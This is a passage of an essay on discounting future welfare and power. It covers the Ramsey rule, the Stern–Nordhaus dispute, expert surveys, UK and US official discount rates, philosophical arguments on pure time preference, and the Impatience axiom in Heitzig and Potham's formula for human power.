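T, the score for a whole history, treats extra periods the way P treats extra people. Suppose η = 1, γ = 0.99 and P is 0 in every period, as with four people who have 2 bits each. T is then −3.3 for a history that stops after ten periods and −6.6 for an endless one. The short history ranks higher because Heitzig and Potham's formula counts nothing after a history ends.

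An approaching end reduces people's power beforehand, because they no longer have time to achieve slow goals. But P would have to fall by about 3.4 bits in each of the ten periods for the short history to score as low as the endless one.

Scoring the empty periods changes the ranking. If the four people stay in the sum at 0 bits after the short history ends, P is −2 in every empty period and T for that history falls to −8.5, below the endless history's score. Any score below 0 for the empty periods would make the endless history better in this example. Applying P only to the people alive in each period doesn't help, because the sum is 0 when nobody is alive, which makes P infinite. An empty world then gets the best possible score, which has the same effect on T as leaving its periods out.

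A plain discounted sum of P is another formula for T that fits most of Heitzig and Potham's conditions. With it, extra periods raise the score when P is above 0 and lower it when P is below 0. But P depends on population size. With eight billion people and ξ = 1, everyone would need about 33 bits of power to bring P up to 0, so a longer future would still lower the score if people had less than that. If we also average P across people, extra periods raise the score whenever everyone has at least some power.

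## Why discount future benefits if later people matter equally?

Heitzig and Potham's score T gives later periods less weight whenever γ is below 1. Governments also discount the future, but they usually discount money. Someone can discount future money heavily and still hold that everyone's welfare counts equally, whenever they live.

Suppose Ada can give up £100 so that Cleo, who will live in the valley a century from now, gets an extra £100. Cleo will be four times as rich as Ada. If the money adds a quarter as much to Cleo's welfare as to Ada's, the council should count Cleo's gain as £25, even though the two women matter equally.

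Economists make this adjustment with a social discount rate, r. A benefit of B pounds in t years has a present value of B/(1 + r)^t. Counting £100 in a century as £25 now corresponds to a rate of about 1.4% a year.

### The Ramsey rule

Let c be the amount a person consumes in a year. Economists often assume that an extra pound adds c^(−θ) to that person's welfare, where θ measures how quickly the welfare from an extra pound falls as people consume more. Someone who consumes twice as much gains half as much from the pound if θ is 1, and a quarter as much if θ is 2.

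When consumption grows by a fraction g each year, an extra pound next year adds (1 + g)^(−θ) times as much welfare as an extra pound now. For small g, that is a reduction of about θg. If welfare also loses weight at a yearly rate δ solely because it comes later, the two reductions add up:

r = δ + θg

This is the Ramsey rule, named after Frank Ramsey, who published the underlying analysis in 1928. In words, the discount rate on consumption is the rate of pure time preference plus the rate at which extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

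With δ = 0, the rate is θg, so it is positive only if people get richer. If consumption fell by 1% a year and θ were 1, r would be −1%, and a pound would be worth more later than now. The rule also uses average consumption, which can mislead when the people affected are not average. If a flood in Cleo's time will hit only the poorest households, and they are no richer than Ada, there is no reason to count their losses at a quarter.

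### Returns on investment

Another reason to discount is that money can earn a return. At 2% a year, £100 grows to about £724 in a century. A flood wall that costs £100 now and will save Cleo £500 in a century is therefore a worse way to help her than investing the £100 for her. This reasoning doesn't make Cleo's welfare count for less, but it works only if somebody will invest the money, leave it alone for a century and pay it to the people the wall would have protected.

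If a society saves exactly the right amount for the future, the return on safe investments equals δ + θg, so both methods give the same rate. Real societies may save too much or too little, so the two rates can differ and governments have to choose a method. HM Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, based its discount rate on returns in the private sector until 2003 and has since used the Ramsey rule.

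Choosing between bond yields and the Ramsey rule as the basis for the discount rate currently makes little difference in the UK. Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) reassessed the rate in the Treasury's manual for judging public projects. Inflation-linked government bonds yielded slightly over 2% in June 2026, while an extended version of the Ramsey rule gave 1.875%.

### Uncertain growth and falling rates

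Uncertainty about growth lowers the discount rate, because an extra pound is worth most in the futures where people turn out to be poor. If growth varies independently from year to year with a standard deviation of σ, the rate falls by about ½θ(θ + 1)σ². With θ = 1 and σ = 3.6%, the reduction is only 0.13 percentage points.

Uncertainty about which rate is right for the whole future matters much more. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that in this case we should average the present values under each possible rate, instead of averaging the rates. The table shows these averages for two equally likely rates, 1% and 5%.

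| Years from now | Value now of £1, at 1% | Value now of £1, at 5% | Average value | Single rate that gives the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £0.990 | £0.952 | £0.971 | 2.96% |
| 10 | £0.905 | £0.614 | £0.760 | 2.79% |
| 100 | £0.370 | £0.008 | £0.189 | 1.68% |
| 200 | £0.137 | £0.0001 | £0.068 | 1.35% |

The single rate starts near 3% and falls towards 1%, because at long distances the 5% case adds almost nothing to the average.

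Christian Gollier, another economist, pointed out that the rate rises with time, rather than falling, if we average the future value of a pound invested now instead of the present value of a future pound. A pound invested now will be worth £2.70 in a century at 1% and £131.50 at 5%. The average is about £67, which corresponds to a rate of 4.3%. Weitzman and Gollier later agreed that the rate should fall towards its lowest possible value once we allow for how much an extra pound would be worth to people in each case.

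How far the discount rate should fall depends on how long periods of slow growth might last. Freeman and Groom examined British consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary ups and downs were too small and too brief to lower long-term rates much. They estimated that the possibility of growth settling at a permanently lower level has a larger effect, reducing the rate by 0.75 percentage points over a century and by little more after that.

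### The risk of extinction

A benefit in a hundred years is worth nothing if nobody is alive to receive it. If humanity has a probability h of dying out each year, the chance that it survives for t years is (1 − h)^t. Multiplying future benefits by this chance has nearly the same effect as adding h to the discount rate.

The economist Nicholas Stern used an h of 0.1% in his 2006 review of climate change for the British government. That implies a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century. An h of 1% would imply 63%, so the risk of extinction can justify a high discount rate only if the forecast is very bleak. Stern included the 0.1% in δ, as economists often do, although it is a forecast rather than a preference for earlier people.

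A constant h also assumes that the danger never changes. If the next century is risky and later ones are safe, benefits in 200 years should count almost as much as benefits in 100. A fixed rate is also unsuitable for judging a policy that reduces the risk, such as a defence against asteroids, because the policy's main benefit is that it lowers h.

### Stern and Nordhaus

Stern's review recommended large and immediate cuts in emissions. The economist William Nordhaus objected that this conclusion depended on a discount rate far below market returns. Stern's settings give a discount rate of about 1.4% a year, and those commonly attributed to Nordhaus give 5.5%. The table shows the present value of $1 million of damage in a hundred years under each, and how it changes when some of Nordhaus's settings replace Stern's.

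| Settings | δ | θ | g | r | Value now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Stern with Nordhaus's g | 0.1% | 1 | 2% | 2.1% | $125,000 |
| Stern with Nordhaus's θ | 0.1% | 2 | 1.3% | 2.7% | $70,000 |
| Stern with Nordhaus's δ | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | $63,000 |
| Stern with Nordhaus's θ and g | 0.1% | 2 | 2% | 4.1% | $18,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,700 |

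With Stern's settings, it is worth spending up to $249,000 now to prevent the damage, about 53 times as much as with Nordhaus's. The two discount rates differ by 4.1 percentage points. δ accounts for 1.4 of these points, about a third, and θ and g together account for the other 2.7. We can't divide the 2.7 points exactly between θ and g because the two are multiplied together, but θ accounts for between 1.3 and 2 points, depending on which we change first.

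Most of the gap would therefore remain if Nordhaus accepted Stern's view that later people's welfare counts equally. The higher θ is also more egalitarian. It raises the discount rate because, if growth continues, people alive today are poorer than later people.

Nordhaus chose δ and θ together so that his model would match observed returns on capital. He could have reached the same 5.5% with a δ of 0.1% and a θ of 2.7, so the dispute was largely about whether the rate should come from ethics or from markets. His rate also falls as growth slows. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) puts his long-term rate at 4.5%, which makes the damage worth about $12,300 now.

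### What economists and philosophers recommend

To find out which views were typical, Drupp and colleagues identified 627 economists who had published on discounting in leading journals since 2000. In 2014 they asked each economist to advise an imaginary international organisation on projects with effects over more than a century. They asked for a discount rate free of project risk, the lowest and highest rates the economist would be comfortable with, and separate values for δ, θ, g and the market interest rate. Of the 197 who replied, 185 gave numbers.

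The economists recommended rates from 0% to 10%, with a median of 2% and a mean of 2.27%. A rate of 2% was acceptable to 77% of them, Stern's 1.4% to 58%, and Nordhaus's 4.5% to 31%.

The economists' most common answer for δ was zero, but the median was 0.5% and the mean 1.1%. Under the Ramsey rule, a δ one percentage point higher should raise the discount rate by one point, but surveyed economists whose δ was one point higher recommended a rate only 0.34 points higher on average.

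Drupp and colleagues put each economist's own values of δ, θ and g into the rule. The mean result was 3.48%, well above the mean recommendation, and only 36 economists had recommended the rate that their values implied. Many attributed the difference to uncertainty or to nature becoming scarcer. If people become richer in manufactured goods while forests disappear, a forest may be worth more to them later, even though extra money is worth less.

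Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, later put the same questions to philosophers who had written on the subject. Of the 46 they found, 29 replied, but only 15 gave any numbers, and some questions got as few as ten answers. The table compares the two groups.

| | Economists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Median recommended rate | 2.0% | 2.4% |
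| Mean recommended rate | 2.27% | 2.27% |
| Median δ | 0.5% | 0% |
| Share choosing δ = 0 | 25% | 64% |
| Median θ | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Mean weight on ethics rather than market returns | 61.5% | 78.5% |

All but one of the philosophers who gave a range would accept 2%. Nesje and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the rates the two groups recommended, though with so few philosophers, only a large difference was likely to show up.

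Philosophers and economists agree on rates partly because their differences cancel out. Among people who answered both questions, the median philosopher chose a δ of 0.075% and a θ of 1.25, while the median economist chose 0.5% and 1. If consumption grows by 1.7% a year, both pairs give a discount rate of exactly 2.2%. In a standard model of climate and the economy, both lead to warming of about 1.4°C by the end of the century. With faster growth, the philosophers' rate would be higher.

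Among those in both groups who favoured a δ above zero, the most common reason was the risk that humanity won't survive. Many philosophers rejected the framework. Several preferred to start from the rights of future people or the duty to sustain the environment, and one thought it unjustified to discount benefits to people worse off than we are. A rate of 2% seems a reasonable compromise for ordinary long-term projects, but the surveys don't show that experts agree on what we owe to later generations.

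### Official rates

The UK's headline discount rate was 3.5% from 2003 until 2026. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) breaks this into 0.5% for δ, 2% for growth with a θ of 1, and 1% for "catastrophic risk". The last item covered the risk of extinction and other events such as natural disasters, and included a small premium because public projects tend to pay off most when the economy is already doing well. The rate fell to 3% for effects more than 30 years away and to 2.5% after 75 years.

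Freeman and Groom recommended cutting g to 1.5%, raising θ to 1.25 and subtracting 0.5% for possible rare economic disasters. With δ still at 0.5%, this gives the 1.875% mentioned above. They rounded it to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, surveys and other countries' rules, then added 1% for the risk of a typical project. The government adopted the headline rate of 3% in its October 2026 budget. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part.

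The review recommended discount rates of 2.5% from year 31 and 2.25% from year 76. On that schedule, £1 million in a hundred years is worth about £78,000 now, compared with £51,000 on the old one. For projects that mainly help in disasters, such as pandemic preparations, it proposed a rate of only 1.5% for the first 30 years, because an extra pound is worth more when society is poorer.

In the United States, the discount rate depends heavily on who is in office. In 2003 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal regulation, told agencies to assess rules at both 3% and 7%. The 3% rate represents how people trade present for future consumption, and the 7% rate represents the return on private investment. In 2023 the Biden administration replaced both with 2%, and the National Law Review reports that this rate was to fall gradually to 1.1% for effects in the 2160s.

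President Trump revoked the revision in early 2025 and restored the 2003 rules, according to *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* by EDGI, a group that monitors federal environmental data. That April, OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025), which also restored the 1992 guidance on federal spending programmes, with its standard discount rate of 7%.

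At a constant discount rate of 2%, a benefit of $1 million in a hundred years is worth $138,000 now. At 3% it is worth $52,000, and at 7% it is worth $1,150. An agency that relied on the 7% figure would hardly ever find it worthwhile to prevent damage a century away, though the 2003 rules let agencies add a calculation at a lower rate when a regulation affects future generations.

### Which reasons apply to power?

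The diminishing value of money has a close parallel in Heitzig and Potham's formula. In the sum inside T, an extra bit of P matters less in periods when P is already high. If P rises by b bits a year, the weight of an extra bit falls at a yearly rate of about

δ + 0.69ηb

where δ is the pure time preference that γ expresses. This has the same form as the Ramsey rule, with η in the place of θ and growth in power in the place of growth in consumption. Heitzig and Potham don't derive it, but it follows from their formula.

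Suppose δ = 0, η = 1 and P will be 1 bit higher in a century. An extra bit in a century then counts half as much as an extra bit now, which is equivalent to a discount rate of about 0.7% a year. If P will instead be 1 bit lower, an extra bit in a century counts twice as much as one now, and the rate is about −0.7%. Someone who fears that later people will have less power therefore can't justify discounting it on the grounds that they will have more.

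A government's discount rate is also a poor choice for γ in T. Most of the UK's rate comes from growth in consumption and from project risk. Since η already gives less weight to periods in which people have more power, a γ based on the official rate would partly count the same effect twice.

Extra money is worth less to people the more they already have, but it is less clear that the same is true of power. The Treasury's earlier rules discounted health at 1.5% instead of 3.5%, leaving out the 2% for growth on the grounds that an extra year of life doesn't become less valuable as incomes rise. Being free to vote or to leave a bad employer seems more like health in this respect, while the choice of a twentieth brand of soap seems more like money.

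The argument from market returns applies least well to power. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift* (2026), the consultant Hayden Holmes points out that people can't trade, save or bank health as they can money. The same is true of much power. If Ben loses his say over the river this year, nothing guarantees him a larger say next year in return. Some kinds of power do lead to more, as when someone who learns to read can then learn a trade, but they have no common rate of return.

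Investment returns still matter when giving people power costs money. Suppose the council can spend £1 million on wells now, or invest it at 2% a year and spend £2.7 million on them in fifty years. Waiting may give people more power in total. The council can compare the two plans by working out how much power each would produce and when, without treating later power as less important.

The effect of uncertainty also carries over, and it increases the weight on future benefits. With η = ρ = 1 and δ = 0, if P in a century is equally likely to be 1 bit higher or 1 bit lower than now, an extra bit then will count either half as much or twice as much as one now. On average it counts 1.25 times as much, even though the expected change in P is zero.

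The risk of extinction applies to power as much as to welfare, since only living people can have either. But if the model of the future already includes the chance that humanity dies out, putting that chance into γ as well would count it twice. T is also higher for histories that end early, unless the empty periods get a bad score, so without such a score a higher risk of extinction would raise T.

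Changing the discount rate is not enough to account for irreversible losses of power. Freeman and Groom recommend assessing extinction and lock-in by the value of keeping options open, not by standard discounting. If selling the river would bind every later council, the loss includes all the decisions those councils could have made after learning more. A lower discount rate gives that loss more weight only if the forecast already includes it.

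## Should welfare count for less because it comes later?

A positive δ makes Cleo's welfare count for less than Ada's even if Cleo is no richer and is certain to exist. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, point out that at 2% a year, a life that starts in 35 years counts half as much as an identical life that starts now. They call this discriminating by date of birth.

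Most philosophers who have written about δ think it should be zero. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, argued that the time at which people live can't affect the value of their happiness "from a universal point of view". He allowed that our effects on later people are less certain, but that is a reason to adjust the forecast, not the value of their happiness. Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, traces such views to the principle that moral judgements may treat people differently only because of properties that matter morally, such as being poor. Being born late doesn't seem to be such a property.

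Parfit accepted that remoteness in time often correlates with facts that matter. But the correlation is rough, so he thought we should account for those facts directly and drop the discount rate. He and the economist Tyler Cowen also compared distance in time with distance in space. If someone carelessly shoots an arrow into a distant wood and wounds a stranger, the fact that the stranger was far away is no excuse, and they thought the same was true of distance in time.

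Small discount rates have large effects over long periods. The table shows how many later lives would count as much as one life now.

| Years from now | δ = 0.1% | δ = 1% | δ = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| 500 | 1.6 | 145 | 1,710 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 21,000 | 2.9 million |

At an annual discount rate of 0.1%, a life in 1,000 years counts for about 0.37 of a life today. At 1% it counts for 0.000048, and at 1.5% for 0.0000003. Someone who used the 1.5% rate a thousand years ago would have let more than two million people die today to save one person then.

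### How much would the present have to give up?

Arrow found it reasonable to treat all generations alike, but concluded that doing so demands too much of the present generation. He took the argument from the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who also had an ethical preference for treating generations equally.

Suppose every generation in the valley harvests 100 sacks of grain, and only Ada's generation can build a canal. Each sack it gives up adds 0.05 sacks to every later harvest. If a generation's welfare is the logarithm of what it has to eat, and N generations follow, total welfare is

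ln(100 − x) + N ln(100 + 0.05x)

where x is the number of sacks that Ada's generation gives up. With 100 later generations, the total is highest when x is 79. Ada's generation then lives on 21 sacks so that each later one can have 104. With 1,000 later generations, the best x is 98.

Most real investments are open to more than one generation, so Arrow also considered a model in which every generation can invest at the same constant return. With δ = 0, each generation should then save a fraction 1/θ of its income, whatever the return. Arrow cited estimates that θ is 1.5 or less, which would mean saving at least two-thirds of income. Ramsey, who first derived the rule, said that it requires far more saving than anyone would normally suggest.

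The model leaves out factors that would lower this figure, such as technical progress that makes later people richer without any saving. Chichilnisky and colleagues argue that cheaper renewable energy has weakened the argument in the case of climate change. They also quote Arrow's later view that the case for limiting carbon dioxide was strong enough not to depend on δ.

Discounting is a clumsy way to limit sacrifice. In Arrow's model, if investments return a fraction α each year, the best saving rate is (α − δ)/(θα). With a return of 5% and θ = 1.5, the discount rate δ of about 1% that Arrow tentatively suggested lowers saving only from 67% to 53%. Lowering it to 20% would require a δ of 3.5%, which would make a life count half as much if it came twenty years later.

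In the canal example, by contrast, a δ of 1% is more than enough. If generations are thirty years apart, it cuts the best gift from 79 sacks to none. But if the canal adds a whole sack to every later harvest for each sack given up, the best gift is 48 sacks even with that δ. A discount rate can therefore rule out modest sacrifices in one case and require huge ones in another.

The philosopher Joseph Heath argued in *Climate Ethics* (2017) that a δ of zero, taken literally, has absurd or extremely radical implications, and that the usual arguments for it are weaker than philosophers suppose. Unacceptable implications are some reason to give up a principle. But a δ of zero requires huge sacrifices only when combined with a duty to produce as much welfare as possible, so we could give up that duty instead.

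### A permission to keep something back

Most people think a person may refuse to give away most of her income, and they don't infer that the people she could have helped matter less than she does. A generation could similarly be allowed to limit what it gives up for later ones. Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that if we believe no generation has to sacrifice more than a certain amount, we should say so directly instead of discounting later people's welfare.

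A permission and a discount rate have different implications when a generation is generous. If Ada's generation gives up 79 sacks when δ is 1%, it makes a mistake because the outcome is worse, whereas the same gift is admirable if the generation merely had permission to keep the grain.

A worry about excessive sacrifice doesn't support discounting later welfare when nobody alive has to sacrifice anything. Suppose the council must bury some waste and can choose between two sites that cost the same. One will leak in 100 years and kill ten people, and the other will leak in 1,000 years and kill twenty. The choice is between two groups of later people, but with a δ of 1%, the second leak counts as almost 4,000 times less bad than the first.

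Following the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, Arrow ended by suggesting that each generation may give itself extra weight while treating all later generations alike. If Ada's generation counts its own welfare four times, the best gift falls from 79 sacks to 19. But with 1,000 later generations, the best gift rises to 92 sacks even with that extra weight, so a firm limit on sacrifice also needs a cap.

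Arrow pointed out that when every generation favours itself in this way, generations save roughly as they would if everyone discounted at a constant rate. He took this as a foundation for a positive δ. But it is a prediction about what self-regarding generations will do, and someone can accept it and still think that all their lives are equally valuable.

### Should policy follow citizens' preferences?

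*Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Robinson, 1990) describes a different argument for discounting, that governments must respect their citizens' time preferences. If most voters care less about the distant future, perhaps a democratic government should too.

According to a summary by Healthcare Economist, Cowen and Parfit replied that such a policy harms future generations. They have no vote, so a majority today can't consent on their behalf. Voters' impatience about their own lives is also poor evidence of what they owe to others. As Chichilnisky and colleagues argue, some people's impatience doesn't justify treating others differently because they were born decades later.

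Citizens may not want to discount later lives. *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (Lloyd 2021) reviews a survey by Shane Frederick in which 64% of people said that a death from pollution in 100 years is as bad as one next year. When Frederick asked people to choose between saving 300 lives in the present generation and saving 100 in each of three generations, 80% chose to save 100 in each.

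But Frederick also asked how many lives a programme would have to save 100 years from now to be as good as one that saves 100 lives this year. The median answer was 324, which corresponds to a δ of about 1.2%. He warned that just asking people to compare present and future lives may suggest to them that future lives should count for less. A government that wanted to follow its citizens' preferences would first have to decide which of these questions to ask.

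### Partiality towards nearer generations

People commonly think it is permissible to care more about their own children than about strangers. Mogensen (2022), in *The only ethical argument for positive δ*, argues that this partiality can justify giving less weight to later welfare (a positive δ). He calls this discounting for kinship. On his argument, the next generation consists of our children, nieces and nephews, and each later generation is more distantly related to us, so it is permissible to care about it less.

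This doesn't require us to think that later people have lower moral status. Mogensen, for example, cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but he doesn't think that everyone else has to care about her most.

Parfit objected that special relationships make no difference to the wrong of inflicting grave harm. Mogensen finds this hard to believe, because turning a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one seems much worse if that one person is your own child.

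Parfit also objected that a constant discount rate would eventually give our descendants less weight than strangers alive today. Mogensen agrees that this limits how far their weight can fall. A rate of 1.5% a year would count one of us as much as 1,710 of our descendants in 500 years. This would be like favouring one of us over 1,710 living strangers, which he considers excessive. He suggests that, leaving aside the risk of extinction, our descendants' weight should probably never drop below 1/500 of our own.

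Another problem with the argument from kinship is that it applies only to our own descendants. A Norwegian who can either help poor people in Bangladesh now or protect future Bangladeshis from floods is typically unrelated to both groups, so kinship gives her no reason to favor people alive now. Mogensen responds by treating climate policy as a decision made by everyone alive today, who together are the ancestors of everyone to come.

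To show how a group could have such reasons, Mogensen imagines two mothers who are strangers and can save people only by working together. The son of one, the daughter of the other and a third person are drowning, and they can save exactly two. Neither mother has a reason of her own to prefer the other's child to the third person, yet together they have most reason to save their two children. Mogensen leaves open whether all of living humanity can have reasons like this as a group.

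In *Longtermist political philosophy*, Barrett and Schmidt (2022) draw on the political theorist Robert Goodin to reply to partiality of this general kind. We expect private citizens to favour their families, but we expect legislators to set such ties aside when they make law. If so, it is strange to build kinship into a government's discount rate. Kinship also gives different people reasons to favour different groups, so it can't show that one future contains more welfare than another.

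### The two missiles

Lloyd defends a bolder view, that nearness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save lives. He imagines a woman who will spend the rest of her life in a bunker with two missiles. One will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days, and the other a town of 6,000 in seventy years. She can disarm only one. Many people Lloyd discussed the case with thought she should save the smaller town. A constant discount rate δ above about 0.26% a year would support that choice.

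Lloyd stipulates that nothing else will stop the second missile, but it's hard to ignore that seventy years is long enough for somebody to disarm it or for the town to move. This may explain the intuition better than a preference for people nearer in time does.

Lloyd explains why nearness matters by appealing to what people can still affect. The woman in the bunker and the residents of the first town in five days' time can influence nearly all the same events. By the time the second missile fires, many of those events will be in the past. Lloyd suggests that people who share the burden of influencing the same events have special obligations to one another, as friends or members of the same nation do.

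On this account, distance in space does not affect the duty to save, because any two people in danger at the same time share the same amount of the future with their rescuer. Lloyd can therefore resist Parfit and Cowen's comparison.

But influencing the same events seems a much weaker tie than friendship. It also applies only to people who have duties themselves, as Lloyd acknowledges. Nearness would then strengthen the woman's duty to save the adults of the first town but not its babies, which is hard to believe.

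Even if Lloyd is right, his view is about duties, and he doesn't claim that a death in seventy years is less bad than a death this week. He also thinks that the duty to save never falls below some minimum, because no delay could justify saving one person now instead of a billion later. A constant δ eventually reduces the duty below that minimum.

### When future people are very numerous

If later lives count equally and there will be enough of them, they can outweigh everything else. Greaves and MacAskill use this reasoning to defend strong longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is the most important moral priority of our time. Weak longtermism is the view that it is only among the most important.

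Barrett and Schmidt report Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate that 10^14 people are still to come, or about 10,000 for every person alive. Greaves and MacAskill's estimates range from 10^18 to 10^45 if humanity might settle other star systems or future minds might be digital. On the cautious estimate, lowering the risk of imminent extinction by one in a billion is worth 100,000 lives on average.

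The value of δ makes a large difference here. Suppose the 10^14 births are spread evenly over a million years. With a δ of 1%, together they count for as much as 10 billion lives now, not much more than the present population. With Mogensen's minimum weight of 1/500, they count for at least 200 billion, so discounting for kinship doesn't prevent the distant future from dominating.

Giving future welfare equal weight doesn't by itself lead to strong longtermism. The argument from extinction also depends on the claim that adding good lives makes the world better, as it does on the total view. People who accept that the future matters most may still be morally permitted to spend much of their time and money on other things. Barrett and Schmidt think there is less reason to object when a great deal is asked of institutions, such as governments, than when it is asked of individuals.

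Focusing on the size of the future can also mislead us about how much good it does to reduce the risk of extinction. The philosopher David Thorstad has shown that if this risk is the same in every century, removing all of this century's risk is worth only as much as one century of human life. Let r be the risk in each century and v the value of living through one. If humanity survives this century, the value of this century and all later ones is v/r on average. Reducing this century's risk from r to zero therefore adds r × v/r = v. When r is higher, there is more risk to remove but the expected future is shorter, and the two effects cancel. The gain can be far larger if the risk will soon fall to a much lower level, so the case for strong longtermism depends heavily on forecasts of later risk.

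### Tiny probabilities

A person who gives money to prevent extinction will almost certainly make no difference. Barrett and Schmidt illustrate this with a choice between saving 100 lives for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion. The second option saves 1,000 lives on average, so someone who maximises expected value has to choose it. Many people think that choice is fanatical.

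Ignoring tiny probabilities has awkward results too. Suppose it is always better to have a chance of saving ten times as many people, even if that chance is one-tenth smaller. A 90% chance of saving 1,000 people is then better than saving 100 for certain, an 81% chance of saving 10,000 is better still, and so on. After 263 steps, the chance is below one in a trillion. If "better than" is transitive, this tiny chance of saving a vast number of people is better than saving 100 for certain. As with Norcross's headaches, we have to accept the conclusion, reject one of the steps or give up transitivity.

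Barrett and Schmidt reply that institutions avoid much of the problem, because a government is far more likely than a single donor to affect the long-term future. They concede that the problem may still apply to individuals who try to change what a government does.

### Ignorance of distant effects

A more serious objection is that we may not know which policies will help. Building an irrigation canal changes who meets whom and which children are born, with effects that nobody can foresee. If we have no evidence about whether these effects are good or bad, we might treat them as cancelling out. But Greaves has argued that we often have some evidence on both sides and no good way to weigh it. For example, irrigation could make the valley stable and prosperous for centuries, or its new wealth could attract invaders.

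Defenders of longtermism reply that some effects are easier to predict, above all the effects of extinction, which would be permanent. This is a good reason to focus on extinction, but it can still be hard to tell whether a particular policy makes extinction less likely.

Uncertainty about whether a benefit will arrive can justify something that looks like discounting. If each year brings some chance that an event will cancel a policy's benefits, later benefits have a lower expected value, as they do under a risk of extinction. The discount rate then depends on the policy and is lower for more durable policies. Sidgwick made this exception, but it gives no reason to count a benefit for less if we are sure it will arrive.

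### The Impatience axiom

In Heitzig and Potham's formula for power, γ is below 1 because their Impatience axiom requires that moving power to an earlier period always raise T. They count the axiom among their mostly standard conditions and don't defend it with any of the arguments above.

The effect of the axiom is easy to see with two periods. Given the other axioms, T ranks histories by f(first P) + γ f(second P), where f is a function that rises with P. Suppose x is less than y. Impatience requires that having y first be better than having x first:

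f(y) + γ f(x) > f(x) + γ f(y)

This simplifies to (1 − γ)(f(y) − f(x)) > 0. Since f(y) is greater than f(x), γ must be less than 1.

Only Impatience keeps γ below 1 in their proof. Requiring T to rise with power in every period only makes γ greater than 0. Without Impatience, γ could be 1. It could even be above 1, which would favour later periods. If we replace Impatience with the requirement that swapping the levels of P in two periods never changes the score, the two sides of the inequality must be equal, so γ must be 1.

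This works because every history in Heitzig and Potham's model has a last period. The sum inside T is therefore finite whatever γ is, and a computer can still start at the last period and work backwards. An endless future would need a separate argument.

The choice of γ can affect how histories rank even over a few periods. Suppose P is 2, 1 and 0 in three successive periods of one history, and 0, 1 and 2 in another. With η = 1 and γ = 0.9, T is −0.59 when power declines and −0.72 when it grows, so the declining history ranks higher. With γ = 1, T is −0.81 for both.

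Mogensen's and Lloyd's views don't support a γ below 1 either, because on both views the weight of later people never falls below some positive minimum. Under another of Heitzig and Potham's axioms, adding the same first period to two histories never changes which ranks higher. The weight must therefore be multiplied by the same factor, γ, in every period, so if γ is below 1, the weight eventually falls below any positive minimum.

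One drawback of setting γ to 1 is that it increases the formula's bias towards histories that end early. With no discounting, extra periods can lower T without limit. If η = 1 and P is 0 in every period, T is about −10 after 1,000 periods and −20 after a million. With γ = 0.99, T is about −6.6 for an endless history.

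## Can an endless future be added up without discounting?

Without discounting, an endless history has no finite T, and totals of welfare have a similar problem. If every generation in the valley has a welfare of 1, the total is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. If every generation has 2, the total is also infinite, so the sum can't rank the second future higher, although everyone in it is better off. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, points out that averages separate these two futures but miss smaller differences. If every generation has 1, the long-run average is 1, and it stays at 1 even if the first million generations have 0 instead.

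Few people expect humanity to last for ever, but Ord shows that infinities are hard to avoid. If humanity has the same chance h of dying out each year, it lasts 1/h years on average. Suppose we don't know h and think that every value between 0 and 1% is equally likely. Humanity is then certain to die out eventually, but its expected lifespan, the average of 1/h over that range, is infinite because values of h close to 0 add so much.

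### Equal treatment against improvement

A stream is a list of welfare levels, one for each generation. In the first stream below, odd-numbered generations have a welfare level of 1 and even-numbered ones have 0. The second stream is the same, except that generation 2 has 1.

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stream | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |
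| Second stream | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |

Under the strong Pareto principle, a change that is better for someone and worse for nobody is an improvement, so the second stream is better. But we can also produce the second stream by reshuffling the first. Generation 2 gets generation 1's welfare, each odd-numbered generation gets the welfare of the next odd-numbered one, and each even-numbered generation from 4 onward gets the welfare of the previous even-numbered one. Each generation's original welfare goes to exactly one generation, so if anonymity covers every reshuffling, the two streams are equally good and no ranking can satisfy both principles.

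Most theorists keep some form of the Pareto principle and weaken anonymity. Finite anonymity, a weaker form, requires a ranking to ignore reshufflings only when they move a finite number of generations. This still leaves some dependence on timing. If an empty period delays the stream 1, 2, 3, … by one step, it becomes 0, 1, 2, 3, …. As Ord notes, taking one unit from every generation in the original stream gives the same result, so anyone who accepts the Pareto principle must rank the delayed stream lower.

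### How stationarity leads to impatience

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, proved that a score for endless streams must favour having the better of two levels first, at least for broad classes of streams, if it meets certain conditions. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* gives them in symbols. In words, they are:

- Continuity: small enough changes in a stream change its score only slightly.
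- Sensitivity: a change in the first period can change the score.
- Non-complementarity: which of two first periods is better does not depend on what follows, and which of two continuations is better does not depend on the first period.
- Stationarity: if two streams have the same first period, removing it and moving everything else one period earlier does not change which is better.
- Boundedness: some stream is at least as good as every other, and some stream is at least as bad.

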